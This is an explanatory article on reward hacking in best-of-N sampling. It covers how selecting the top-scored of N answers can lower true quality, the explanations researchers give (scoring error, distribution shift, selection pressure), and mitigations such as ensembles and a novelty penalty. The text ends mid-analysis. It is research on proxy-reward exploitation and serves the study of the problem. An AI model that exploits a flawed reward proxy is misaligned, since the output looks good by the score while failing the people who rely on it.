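# Whether scoring errors, distribution shift or selection pressure cause reward hacking in best-of-N sampling

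## How best-of-N sampling works and how more candidates can make it worse

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program samples N answers to the same prompt from a fixed model (the base model), uses a second model to score each one, and returns the highest-scoring answer. Some researchers call this reranking or rejection sampling. The second model is usually a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. It can also be a verifier for solutions to math problems or, in robotics, a simulator that predicts where a movement will end.

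Much of the appeal of best-of-N sampling is its simplicity. The base model's weights stay unchanged, the N draws can run in parallel, and the main choice is N. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI said that the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, its 2021 web-browsing question-answering system, and that even the best of four gave a marked gain in human preference.

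The score is a proxy for what the user wants, such as a correct, helpful or safe answer. How well an answer meets that goal is its true reward. The program can't rank candidates by true reward because it isn't available at selection time. Experimenters measure it afterwards by checking the selected answers against a key, asking people, or treating a larger reward model as ground truth. If the score always ranked candidates in the same order as the true reward, more candidates could only help.

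In practice, more candidates sometimes make the selected answer worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and selected among them with an openly available reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose to 79.3% at the best N and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% at the best N to 1.7%. The average score of the selected answer cannot have fallen, because adding candidates to a pool never lowers its maximum score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier found the same rise and fall using a large reward model in place of human judges. Reward hacking here means that the expected true reward of the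 selected answer falls as N grows while its expected score rises.

### Which answers get selected

Best-of-N sampling is easier to understand if we track answers by rank instead of score. For a given prompt, each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the base model's answers that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the model's answers. A newly sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed, because u depends only on how the answer ranks among the model's own answers.

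Now draw N answers. One of them, at rank u, wins if the other N − 1 all land below it. Each does so with probability u, so the chance is u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, which brings in a factor of N, and the rank of the selected answer therefore has density N u^(N−1). Write Q(u) for the average true reward of the answers at rank u. This is the reward-by-rank curve. Averaging it over the places where the winner may land gives the expected true reward of the selected answer:

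V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a full proof and trace the construction to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The derivation assumes that the draws are independent and that no two answers tie. If the program breaks ties at random, we can handle them by averaging the true reward within each group of tied answers. The identity holds for each prompt and, with Q averaged over prompts, for a whole test set.

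Q(u) depends on both the reward model and the base model, so replacing either one changes the curve. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers does no harm if the base model never writes them. The weight N u^(N−1) depends only on the selection rule, so it is the same however good the reward model is. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves V(N) unchanged.

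At N = 1 the weight is flat and V(1) is the average quality of the base model. As N grows, the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores whenever at least one of the N answers does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This probability is 47% at N = 64, which Gui and colleagues round to half. At N = 512, the largest pool in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, it is above 99%, and 40% of selections come from the top 0.1%.

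If Q rises across all ranks, V(N) must rise too, because a larger N only moves weight towards higher ranks. V(N) can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere. For V(N) to fall at large N, Q must fall in the upper tail, the small share of answers with the highest scores, because hardly any weight remains elsewhere. As N grows without limit, V(N) approaches the value of Q at the highest rank.

### One bad answer in a thousand

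Suppose the reward model gives 999 in every 1,000 of the base model's answers a score equal to their true reward, and these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1, above all the others. The curve Q then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 until u = 0.999, and drops to 0 for the last thousandth.

The program returns a decent answer only if none of the N candidates is worthless, which happens with probability 0.999^N. The best of N evenly spread values averages N/(N+1). Hence

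V(N) = 0.999^N × N/(N+1)

and the integral above gives the same result.

| N | Expected score of the selected answer | Expected true reward, V(N) | Chance that the selected answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 63.2% |

The peak comes near N = 31 because that is roughly where the gain from one more candidate equals the added risk. Another candidate improves the best decent answer by about 1/N², which shrinks quickly as N grows. It also adds a risk of about one in 1,000 of losing nearly everything, and that risk does not shrink as quickly. The two balance when N² is about 1,000. From about N = 700, the user would do better to take a single answer at random.

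Standard benchmarks would barely reveal the defect. They test whether a reward model can identify the better of two randomly chosen answers, and this one does so 99.8% of the time. Gui and colleagues criticize such benchmarks in general for averaging over a region that best-of-N rarely selects from, and the toy case is a clear example.

### A growing gap, a plateau and a fall

The overestimation gap is the expected score of the selected answer minus its expected true reward. In the toy case it equals the last column of the table, since the score overstates the value of each worthless answer by exactly 1. The gap starts to widen with the second candidate, but the true reward keeps improving up to N = 31. A widening gap is therefore not proof of harm, and stopping at N = 1 to avoid it would give up almost half of the available quality.

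The gap between the selected answer's score and its true reward also depends on the score's units, unlike the true reward itself, so the gap is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. This score is wrong about every answer but ranks them all perfectly, so it can never cause a decline. A score of exactly twice the true reward is more misleading to an analyst, because the gap grows with N even though the selection is flawless.

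Q can also plateau. Suppose that a reward model ranks the lower nine tenths of the answers correctly and puts the top tenth in random order. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Q rises to 0.9 across the lower nine tenths and stays at 0.95 across the top tenth. V(N) then climbs towards 0.95 and levels off. Extra candidates waste computing time but do no harm, even if the winners' scores keep rising.

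Reward hacking, in the sense given above, occurs only when the true reward declines, and that decline can take more than one form. Khalaf and colleagues list the possible shapes for a curve with at most one turn: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the start. The last should be treated separately because the reward model does harm from N = 2 onward, so no choice of N makes it useful for this base model and task. Gui and colleagues found both a decline from the start and a decline after an initial rise among reward models that ranked computer programs, and they warn against giving the two the same name.

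A robotics experiment shows how hard it can be to tell the outcomes apart in real data. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose N short movements. They scored each one in a simulator with deliberate errors, then scored the selected movement again in the same simulator without the errors. Pooled over 60 task cases and three kinds of error, the share of episodes that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. On average, then, the errors reduced the gain but did not cause a fall.

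The results look much worse on single tasks. On one that involved handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, or from five successes in ten episodes to one. On another, which involved placing a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 over the same range while the accurate reward fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014, but the robot almost never completed the task at any N, so there was no early improvement to lose. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these tasks because the effect is strong there. They also use a looser definition of reward hacking, which counts a growing gap between predicted and accurate reward if neither the accurate reward nor the robot's behavior improves to match the rise in predicted reward. Their pooled result and their soda result are both evidence about imperfect scorers, but only the soda result is evidence of a decline.

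### How far selection moves the answers

The literature often uses "distribution shift" for two different things. Pool shift is the difference between the base model's answers and the answers used to train the reward model. For example, using a reward model trained on chatbot conversations to rank proofs creates a pool shift, which is the same at every N. Winner shift is the difference between the selected answers and the base model's ordinary ones. It is zero at N = 1 and grows with N. The toy case has a large winner shift, since worthless answers make up 0.1% of what the base model writes and 63% of what best-of-1,000 selects. We can't tell whether it also has a pool shift, because the reward model's training data isn't specified.

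The usual measure of winner shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each selected answer has a ratio, which is the probability that best-of-N returns it divided by the probability that the base model writes it in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For example, if a program keeps drawing from the base model until an answer falls in some fixed set and returns that answer, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base model. If that probability is one in ten, the divergence is 2.3 nats.

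For best-of-N the calculation takes one line, provided the base model practically never writes the same answer twice. The ratio of the two probabilities at rank u is then N u^(N−1), its logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u, and the average of log u over the winners is −1/N. The result is

log N − (N−1)/N

which is 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. The best of 1,000 answers is about as far from the base model as a filter that admits one answer in 370. Growth is slow after that: OpenAI puts the N needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

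*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which researchers had used for years as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1, which is plausible for long free-form answers at moderate N but much less so for short ones.

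The bound depends on N but not on answer quality. By this measure, a perfect scorer and the scorer in the toy case move the selected answers equally far from the base model, yet at N = 1,000 the perfect scorer brings quality close to the maximum and the toy scorer ruins the output. Wahi argues that distance measures in general have this limitation, because a scorer may stay accurate after a large move in one direction, while a small move in another may reach an existing scoring error. The divergence also doesn't depend on the reward model's training data, so it gives no information about pool shift.

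### Goodhart's law and the competing explanations

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in a looser wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In best-of-N sampling, the measure is the score and the pressure is selection pressure, meaning how strongly the selection rule favours high scores. Selection pressure depends on N and on how much more likely the rule is to pick the top-scoring candidate than those scoring just below it.

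*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants. The causal variant requires someone to intervene in the process that produces the measure, and the adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. Best-of-N sampling from a fixed model involves neither, at least in the simple setting. The other two variants, regressional and extremal, can arise from selection alone.

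Regressional Goodhart occurs when the score equals the true reward plus random noise. A very high score is probably due partly to quality and partly to luck, so the answer's true reward tends to be lower than its score. In the simplest model, where the noise is normally distributed, the true reward falls short of the score but does not decline as the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that answers above a high threshold are still better on average than the rest. Gao and colleagues conclude that this mechanism alone, with well-behaved noise, would make the true reward rise steadily with the score, and they attribute the decline in their own curves mainly to the extremal variant.

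Random noise can do real harm if enough of it is extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large goal values. Then, among the top values of the measure, a higher measure goes with a lower goal.

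In extremal Goodhart, selection picks candidates from a region where the usual relation between score and true reward no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The relation may have been a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to data that curve further out. Or the relation may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

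The toy case closely fits the second of these models, because the score and the true reward agree for every answer except the top-scoring one, where they differ by 1. It also fits the regressional description, because the error can be treated as noise that is 0 for 999 answers and 1 for the thousandth, and selection picks the answer with the noise. Both names describe the pattern of errors and can apply to the same pattern, so naming a decline does not by itself establish what caused it.

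Researchers give three explanations for why a larger N can make results worse. Khattar and colleagues attribute the problem to a scorer that gives high marks to bad candidates, and argue that more search would keep helping if the scorer were accurate. Yu and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift. They say a larger N brings in atypical answers from outside the reward model's training distribution, which score well because of accidental patterns rather than quality. Khalaf and colleagues attribute it to the selection rule, because taking the highest of many imperfect scores favours overestimates, an effect known from auctions as the winner's curse.

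The toy case offers some support for each of the three explanations. The reward model makes a scoring error by overrating one answer in 1,000. Distribution shift may be involved, because its training data may well have contained nothing like that answer. Selection pressure also makes the error more harmful. The error takes away almost none of the value to the user at N = 1 but most of it at N = 1,000, with no change to either model.

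## The case that reward-model error is the cause

The most direct explanation of reward hacking in best-of-N sampling is that the reward model ranks some bad answers above good ones. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to a misspecified preference model, meaning one whose scores don't match what people want. The case rests on a short proof and on experiments that change only the scorer.

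### A perfect ranking never makes the answer worse

Suppose a scorer ranks every answer to a prompt in order of true reward. The program has drawn N answers, holds the best one, and now draws another. It replaces the old answer only if the new one scores higher, which means the new one has a higher true reward. No draw can lower the true reward of the selected answer, so a decline requires at least one pair of answers that the scorer ranks in the wrong order. This holds for every pool, not only on average, and requires no assumption about the base model, the prompt or the scorer's training data.

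Gui and colleagues work out what one more candidate is worth when the ranking is imperfect. The extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current leader. For any rank u, the leader of N answers lies below u with probability u^N, and the newcomer lies above u with probability 1 − u. When both happen, the selection jumps across u and picks up whatever change in true reward the reward-by-rank curve Q has there. Adding up these changes over all ranks gives

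V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight u^N (1 − u) is never negative and is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding another candidate depends mostly on the part of the curve near the current leader. Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q. Increasing N can smooth out a dip in the curve but can't create one. Anyone who blames the reward model can therefore argue that selection only exposes a fault that was already in the ranking at N = 1.

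Scoring errors can cause reward hacking in best-of-N only if they change how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, because best-of-N compares only those answers. In Wahi's example, the score equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward model whose only error was to add two points to every answer about medicine and five to every answer about cooking would still select perfectly. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they shifted and rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments, noting that it made no difference to best-of-N. For the same reason, recalibrating a reward model can't fix a decline if the new scores keep the old order.

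The proof shows that V(N) can decline only if the reward model makes ranking errors, but not that ranking errors always cause a decline. The reward model in the earlier example, which puts the top tenth of answers in random order, makes many ranking errors, yet V(N) never falls. Because the proof guarantees that a perfect scorer prevents a decline, people who blame distribution shift or the selection rule would expect that result too. An experiment with a perfect scorer therefore can't distinguish between the explanations. Experiments that vary the size or kind of error are more informative.

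### Deliberate errors in a robot simulator

The robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues comes close to changing only the scorer. Their robot-control model, π0.5, proposes movements based on images and a written instruction, and a simulator predicts what each movement would do over the next five control steps. The score gives equal weight to safety and progress. The safety part counts predicted violations, such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The progress part rewards steps towards the goal, such as gripping an object or moving it closer to its target. The robot carries out the top-scoring proposal, and the process repeats for up to 200 control steps.

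Khattar and colleagues ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N between 1 and 75, and compared an accurate simulator with three faulty ones. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The faults affected only the scores, because the program restored the simulator's state before the robot moved.

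| Simulator used for scoring | N | Episodes completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (single proposal) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Three faulty simulators, pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The errors hurt safety more than task completion. On average, the robot kept about half of the gain in safe completion with the faulty simulators, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations. With 600 episodes per condition, safe completion has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the table can't reliably rank the three faults by that measure. The difference in violations between the accurate simulator and the faulty ones is much clearer. The robot did no worse at N = 75 than at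 N = 1 in any of the three faulty conditions.

Some tasks besides the soda handover described earlier also showed declines. In one group of tasks near people, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The fall persisted when Khattar and colleagues increased the repetitions from 10 to 18 per task. In a banana-placing task with the under-responsive arm, violations rose from four in ten episodes at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50, although the robot finished the task every time. Performance on a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks fell from 34% to 14% between N = 30 and N = 50, but partly recovered at N = 75, and the pattern weakened with more repetitions. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and some overlap. The examples show that scoring errors can produce a decline, but not how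 often this happens.

Two of these declines, in the groups with the over-responsive arm, don't count as reward hacking in the strict sense because the average predicted reward also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. It couldn't have fallen over a fixed set of situations, but each movement changes the situation in which the robot makes its next choice, so runs with different N pass through different situations. The perfect-ranking proof covers only single decisions for the same reason. The obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy object positions fit the definition better. Between N = 30 and N = 75, their predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

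Khattar and colleagues avoided the problem of changing situations by reanalysing saved decisions. They distinguished two ways an unsafe movement can win. The simulator may predict the violation but give the movement such a high progress score that it wins anyway, which could also happen with an accurate simulator, or it may miss the violation altogether. To isolate the missed violations, they took decisions from 40 of the task cases with noisy object positions, discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and picked the best remaining one. As they increased the number of saved candidates from the first five to all 75, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 to 161.

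Part of that rise may come from the counting method, which leaves out decisions in which the simulator predicted every candidate to be unsafe. This excludes 268 decisions with five candidates and none with 75. Even so, missed violations also rose in separate runs with the faulty arms, from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. No filter that uses only the simulator's predictions can catch these movements, which is a strong argument for improving the simulator. But the simulator was just as inaccurate with five candidates as with 75, so its errors alone can't explain the increase.

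If scoring errors are the cause, repairing the score should help. Khattar and colleagues tried this by fitting new weights for safety and progress. In the tasks near people, the new weights reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75. The repair didn't work in general. Across 57 cases they had not used for fitting, the new weights raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% with the over-responsive arm but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% with the under-responsive one. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

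Soft best-of-N, which chooses at random among the candidates but favours high scores, was somewhat more successful with the same faulty scores. At N = 75 and with well-chosen settings, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the under-responsive arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. These differences are small relative to the sampling error, and no single setting was best throughout. If they are real, a better selection rule can recover some of the loss without improving the scorer.

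### Larger reward models and more training data

The idea that a better reward model postpones the decline goes back to Gao and colleagues in 2022. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which marked the answer it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-N with each one and scored the selected answers with the gold model. The labels contained no random mistakes, so careless or inconsistent annotators can't have caused the observed decline.

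A simple formula fitted the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which follows from N by the formula given earlier. The gain in gold score over the base model is then

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If a better reward model halves β and leaves α alone, the peak becomes twice as high and lies at twice the value of d. In terms of N this is a big change, because a peak at N = 10 would move to about N = 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at up to N = 60,000.

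With the same base model and amount of data, larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also gave higher gold scores and a milder decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Enlarging the base model, which generates the samples, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had much less effect on the decline. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence for blaming the reward model, because the decline depended much more on the reward model than on the base model. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of base model, both from the GPT-3 family.

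*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for how the gain in gold score grows with the amount of reward-model training data. The study used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. At the best N for each reward model, the gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

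Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the diminishing returns. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all possible answers suits a given prompt, the data cover about 2pM suitable ones. When true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of that many answers beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Selecting harder can't push the gain past this limit, because the data contain no information about any other answers. The limit explains why the gain stops growing but not why it reverses, since the gain could in principle stay at its maximum.

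The experiment is also somewhat ambiguous, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest set covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The extra data may have helped by making the reward model more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, or by making fewer of the test answers unfamiliar.

### Noisy labels and disagreement between reward models

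Real preference data contain many contradictory labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. Dubois and colleagues, who released the AlpacaFarm preference data in 2023, tested what happens when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Ichihara and colleagues report that best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16 in that test. If so, realistic label noise can make the decline start at values of N that people actually use.

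However, more data still helps when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues retrained their smaller reward models with 33.6% of the labels randomly changed, keeping the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the test answers the same. The best achievable gain still grew roughly with the square root of log M, although the fit was slightly looser.

Some of a reward model's errors come from chance events in training, such as the random initial weights and the order of the data. Others recur in every model trained on the same data. An ensemble, which is a group of reward models that score the same answers, can help tell these apart. Write the score that model j gives to an answer y as

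s_j(y) = r(y) + b(y) + e_j(y)

where r is the true reward, b is an error that all the models share, and e_j is an error specific to model j. If the specific errors are independent and equally large, averaging k models divides their variance by k. The shared error b stays as it was. It also adds nothing to the disagreement between the models, so a rule that penalizes disagreement can't detect it.

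Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward, and N went up to 12,500. With clean labels, the true reward did not decline under any of the three methods, and final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a typical single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the true reward still declined under averaging but not under the two more cautious methods, and the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75%.

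These results suggest that much of the decline with a single reward model came from errors that vary between training runs. All five models were trained on the same wrong labels, yet combining their scores cautiously prevented a decline. The combination would not have filtered out an answer that all five models overrated equally. Still, the models may disagree most about answers unlike their training data, in which case penalizing disagreement also steers selection away from unfamiliar answers. The benefit of ensembles is therefore also compatible with the distribution-shift explanation.

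*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) also studied ensembles of reward models and found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Errors shared by all the models in an ensemble are an obvious possible cause of the hacking that remains. If annotators consistently prefer answers that only look right, every reward model trained on their labels will tend to make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't capture this kind of error, because it treats the labels as the truth.

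### Why only some reward models cause a decline

One objection is that all reward models make errors, but only some of them cause a decline. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) applied six highly ranked reward models to sets of 10,000 saved answers to mathematics and programming problems. The success rate of a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct answer, climbed quickly with N. When the reward models chose from the same answers, accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. If all six are imperfect, the presence of error alone can't explain why their results differed.

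The reply is that where an error falls in the scoring matters more than whether there is one. Suppose the reward model in the toy case gave the one worthless answer in 1,000 a middling score instead of the top one. The program would then select a worthless answer about twice in 100,000 tries at N = 10, and practically never at N = 100. When the worthless answer gets the top score, the program selects one 1% of the time at N = 10 and 9.5% of the time at N = 100. The change in score would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, which would rise from 99.8% to 99.9%.

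Gui and colleagues generalize this to a bound. If two reward models have the same reward-by-rank curve except among the top share δ of answers, their values of V(N) can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of the true reward. An error confined to that top share therefore has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 in the toy case. So a reward model that looks safe in a test with a few hundred candidates may still cause a decline with several thousand.

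Another experiment tested the effect of location by changing only what the reward model read. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and both conditions used these same answers. When the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, read both the question and the answer, the accuracy of the selected answers showed no statistically clear decline. When it read only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

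The clear decline appeared only when the reward model saw the answer alone. It disappeared when Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the missing question was not enough to explain it, and they suspect that the change of format played an important part. The most useful comparison is with showing the reward model the wrong question. Its overall accuracy was similar in the two conditions: it ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the wrong question and 58% with the answer alone. But its top 1% of answers were correct slightly more often than the average answer with the wrong question, and slightly less often with the answer alone.

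A reward model can score correct answers higher on average and still give its highest scores to incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores, but that the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out. As the number of candidates grows, selection depends less on the average scores and more on the extremes, where a wider spread can favor incorrect answers. Overall accuracy is still a useful warning sign, because Gui and colleagues found that across existing reward models it predicted harmful selection about as well as their measure of the upper tail.

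Because it matters where the errors fall, the reward model is not the whole explanation. The harm also depends on which answers the base model writes and whether N is large enough for the sample to include the overrated ones. Correcting the reward model's ranking would still prevent a decline at every N, but that doesn't explain why errors would gather among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues suggest one possible reason. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length and keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra text no longer improves them.

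## The case that the answers lie outside what the reward model learned

Researchers who blame distribution shift generalize from cases like the one about length, in which the reward model goes wrong only on answers unlike its training data. Training fits the reward model to people's labels for certain kinds of answer, but it doesn't control the scores of other kinds. Some of those scores are too low and others too high. Best-of-N rarely returns answers whose scores are too low, so the mistakes that reach the user are mostly overestimates.

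This would explain why errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Answers close to the training data get very high scores mainly by being very good. Answers further away can also get them by accident, and if excellent answers are rare, these accidental high scores may outnumber the deserved ones. Yu and colleagues add that this is hard to fix with more labeling, because annotators can collect representative examples of good answers but nobody can list every way a bad answer might earn a high score.

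This argument has two versions. In pool shift, even the base model's ordinary answers are unfamiliar to the reward model, while in winner shift only the selected answers are. Evidence for one version isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar base models

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a puzzle testbed for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a small test of pool shift. The researchers trained a reward model on answers from the same model that later wrote the candidates, so there was little pool shift at first. On new problems of a familiar kind, best-of-N raised accuracy from 43.4% to 60%, and selecting with the reward model was nearly as accurate as selecting with the true reward. On problems of an unfamiliar kind, the gap between the two was much larger, especially with more candidates.

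That result shows that pool shift makes selection worse, but not that it causes a decline. A selector that uses the true reward improves as the pool grows, so the gap between it and the reward model would widen even if the reward model's scores were random.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested how well reward models cope with distribution shift by keeping the problems the same and changing the model that answered them. The same reward models ranked answers from two chat models, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. For both, more candidates helped in most cases, except for some results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Whether extra candidates helped therefore seems to have depended more on the task than on which model wrote the answers. A fuller comparison would also train reward models on Llama's answers and swap the roles, because otherwise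 a difference between the two chat models could be mistaken for an effect of the reward models' familiarity with the answers.

Gui and colleagues found that the risk of a decline depends on which base model is paired with which reward model. Their input-format experiment also fits distribution shift, since the clear decline appeared when the reward model was given answers without the usual conversation format.

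However, quality can decline without unfamiliar answers, so unfamiliarity can be only one source of harmful scoring errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N with pools of up to 2,048 summaries to compare several scorers, including ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE has no training data, so no summary can lie outside what it learned. Yet the results suggested that under heavy selection, quality fell much faster with ROUGE than with the reward models. In the robot simulator described earlier, Khattar and colleagues put the errors in by hand, for familiar and unfamiliar movements alike, and still saw declines on some tasks.

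### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Caution, a method from Yu and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to act on the distribution-shift explanation. It lowers the score of answers that a second network predicts badly. This reverses curiosity, an idea from reinforcement learning in which a program earns extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly.

Given a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model's first ten layers turn the text into a list of numbers, T(x, y). Yu and colleagues froze these layers and trained a smaller network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers from the same text. The training set had up to 5,000 examples, made from GSM8K training problems and the base model's answers to them. It needed no correctness labels.

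After training, the predictor's output P(x, y) is close to T(x, y) for text like the training examples and usually further off for other text. The squared distance between the two measures how unfamiliar the answer is:

α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The program then selects the candidate with the highest value of

s(x, y) − λ α(x, y)

where s is the ordinary score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues first put s and α on a common scale, so that neither dominates merely because of its units.

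They tested the method in the Llama-3.2 experiment described earlier, which used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The predictor learned only from GSM8K, so the tests on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard show how it performs on new kinds of problem. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
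|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the best result by about three points. On BigBench-Hard, it cut the decline by about half. Yu and colleagues describe the GSM8K accuracy as rising steadily with N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the accuracy at the best N.

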